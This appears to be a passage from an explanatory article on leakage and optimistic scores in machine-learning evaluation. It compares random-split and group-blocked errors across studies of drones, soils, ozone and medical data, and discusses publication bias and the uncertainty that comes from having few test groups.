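Roth concludes that selection on the test set matters most for ordinary tables of independent rows. Part of the 0.040 gain is real, however, because it was measured against a randomly picked configuration, and some configurations are better than others. A gain of 0.035 remained in data sets of 100,000 rows, where chance has almost no effect.

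The study contains very little evidence on related samples. Nearly all its experiments treat the rows as independent, and most public data sets no longer have the columns that would identify a person or batch. If some rows were related, even the supposedly correct procedure gave optimistic scores. The time-ordered result is uneven. The AUC rose in only 57% of the 14 data sets, and for credit card fraud it rose by 0.12 in a sample of 20,000 transactions but by 0.013 in the full set of 284,000.

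Korkmaz's software package bioLeak calculates a paired index of inflation. The user runs a leaky and a careful version of an analysis several times, and the index is the average difference between their scores, with less weight on unusual runs. The package tests significance only if both versions use the same folds. Random and blocked splits cannot have the same folds, so for that comparison it returns only an estimate of the difference.

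Korkmaz's example uses 2,015 related tumour samples from 14 studies of ovarian cancer. The index was 0.181 in AUC, but the leaky version included inputs derived partly from the outcome. In a separate step-by-step comparison, changing only the split, from whole studies to random rows, raised the AUC by 0.035.

### What makes the gap larger or smaller

In the simple model of batch offsets, the error ratio approaches √(1 + B/N) when the training set contains many samples from the test sample's batch, where B is the variance of the offsets and N is the variance of the noise. A ratio of 1.4 means that the two variances are about equal, and a ratio of 2 means that B is three times N. Errors in the reference values count as noise, so an imprecise laboratory method brings the ratio closer to 1, as it did for the Montana soils.

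The model's inputs also have to identify the group, and several of them may do so. Shulman suspected that absolute position in the room identified the flight in the drone data, and so trained a second network whose only position input was the distance from the planned path. Its error ratio after one second was 1.20, no lower than the first network's. Other inputs, such as battery voltage, may have identified the flight equally well.

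The gap tends to shrink as the number of groups grows, as it did in the simulated patients and the Parkinson's recordings, partly because a new group is then more likely to resemble a known one. But the blood pressure network was trained on almost 2,500 people and still had an error ratio of 1.48, probably because about 325 segments per person were enough for it to learn what each person's pulse looked like.

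Flexible models usually lose more than simple ones:

| Data | Simpler model | Ratio | More flexible model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant biomass, new site or year | PLS | 1.15 | local PLS | 1.32 |
| Ozone, new station | linear regression | 1.7 | random forest | 5.0 |
| Blood pressure, new people | small network | 0.95 | deep network | 1.48 |
| Chlorophyll, whole sea | band ratio | 1.06 | forest with coordinates | 1.57 |

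Roth found the same pattern after adding copies of test rows to the training data. When the share of copies rose from 5% to 30%, the difference in AUC inflation between an unrestricted decision tree and logistic regression grew from 0.011 to 0.064.

A flexible model with a high ratio can still be the right choice. The random forest still had the lowest ozone error at new stations, although the random forest for chlorophyll did worse than the band-ratio model. Developers should choose a model by its error on new groups and use the ratio only to judge how far to trust the random-split score.

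### Why published gaps may be unrepresentative

The table above is subject to publication bias, because it draws on studies that published both scores, and several of their authors set out to demonstrate a problem. A researcher who finds that a well-known result collapses under a stricter test can publish an article about it, while one who finds no difference may mention it in a supplement or not at all. Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues (2023) warn in *REFORMS*, a set of reporting standards, that publication bias affects machine learning research too, and that findings that fail to replicate are cited more often than those that replicate.

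The biomass study shows how much the choice of characteristic and method could affect the reported optimism. Its 42 ratios for new sites and years (21 characteristics, two methods) range from 0.83 to 2.29, with a median of 1.25. An article covering only sucrose and the local method would have reported that the error more than doubled.

Shulman's first, exploratory experiment on the drone data also produced a large gap. A review then found that the two training sets were not comparable and that test flights could have entered the data used to decide when to stop training. Shulman fixed these faults and wrote down the criteria before rerunning the experiment, and the rerun gave the negative result.

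Selection can also make the optimism look smaller than it is. A manufacturer with a good score on a random split has little reason to publish a poor score on a blocked one, so some of the largest gaps may be unpublished.

### Few groups make the blocked score uncertain

A blocked score can be imprecise even with thousands of samples if they come from only a few sites. Suppose a model's errors at six sites are 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5, 3.0 and 3.5 g/kg, the same range as for organic carbon in Montana, with equally many samples at each site. The overall RMSE is 2.4 g/kg. If the six sites are a random draw from all the sites where someone might use the model, the 95% interval runs from about 1.1 to 3.2 g/kg. If the random-split error is 1.26 g/kg, the ratio of blocked to random-split error could be anywhere from 0.9 to 2.5. Having 24 sites with the same spread of errors would narrow the RMSE interval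 to 2.0 to 2.7 g/kg, while taking more samples from the original six would hardly narrow it.

Retraining the model many times doesn't solve the problem either. Shulman calculated the standard error of the difference between the two drone networks as

√(σ_a²/I + σ_b²/J + σ_e²/(IJ))

where I is the number of test flights, J the number of training runs, and the three variances describe differences between flights, differences between runs and whatever remains. Additional runs shrink the second and third terms but leave the first unchanged. The result also depends on what counts as a group. Twelve of the 26 test flights followed the same trefoil path. When Shulman grouped the flights by path and speed, the interval for the difference widened to −0.140 to +0.017 metres, about twice its original width.

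The usual confidence intervals from cross-validation are too narrow even for independent rows, because the folds share most of their training data. Roth checked the common formula, which divides the standard deviation of the five fold scores by √5 and multiplies it by 1.96. 95% of the resulting intervals should have contained the AUC on a large held-out sample, but only 55% did. Leaving out the division by √5 raised the share to about 87%.

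A single held-out group, such as the 2008 oats or the 2018 mangoes, is not enough to calculate an interval for new harvests or seasons.
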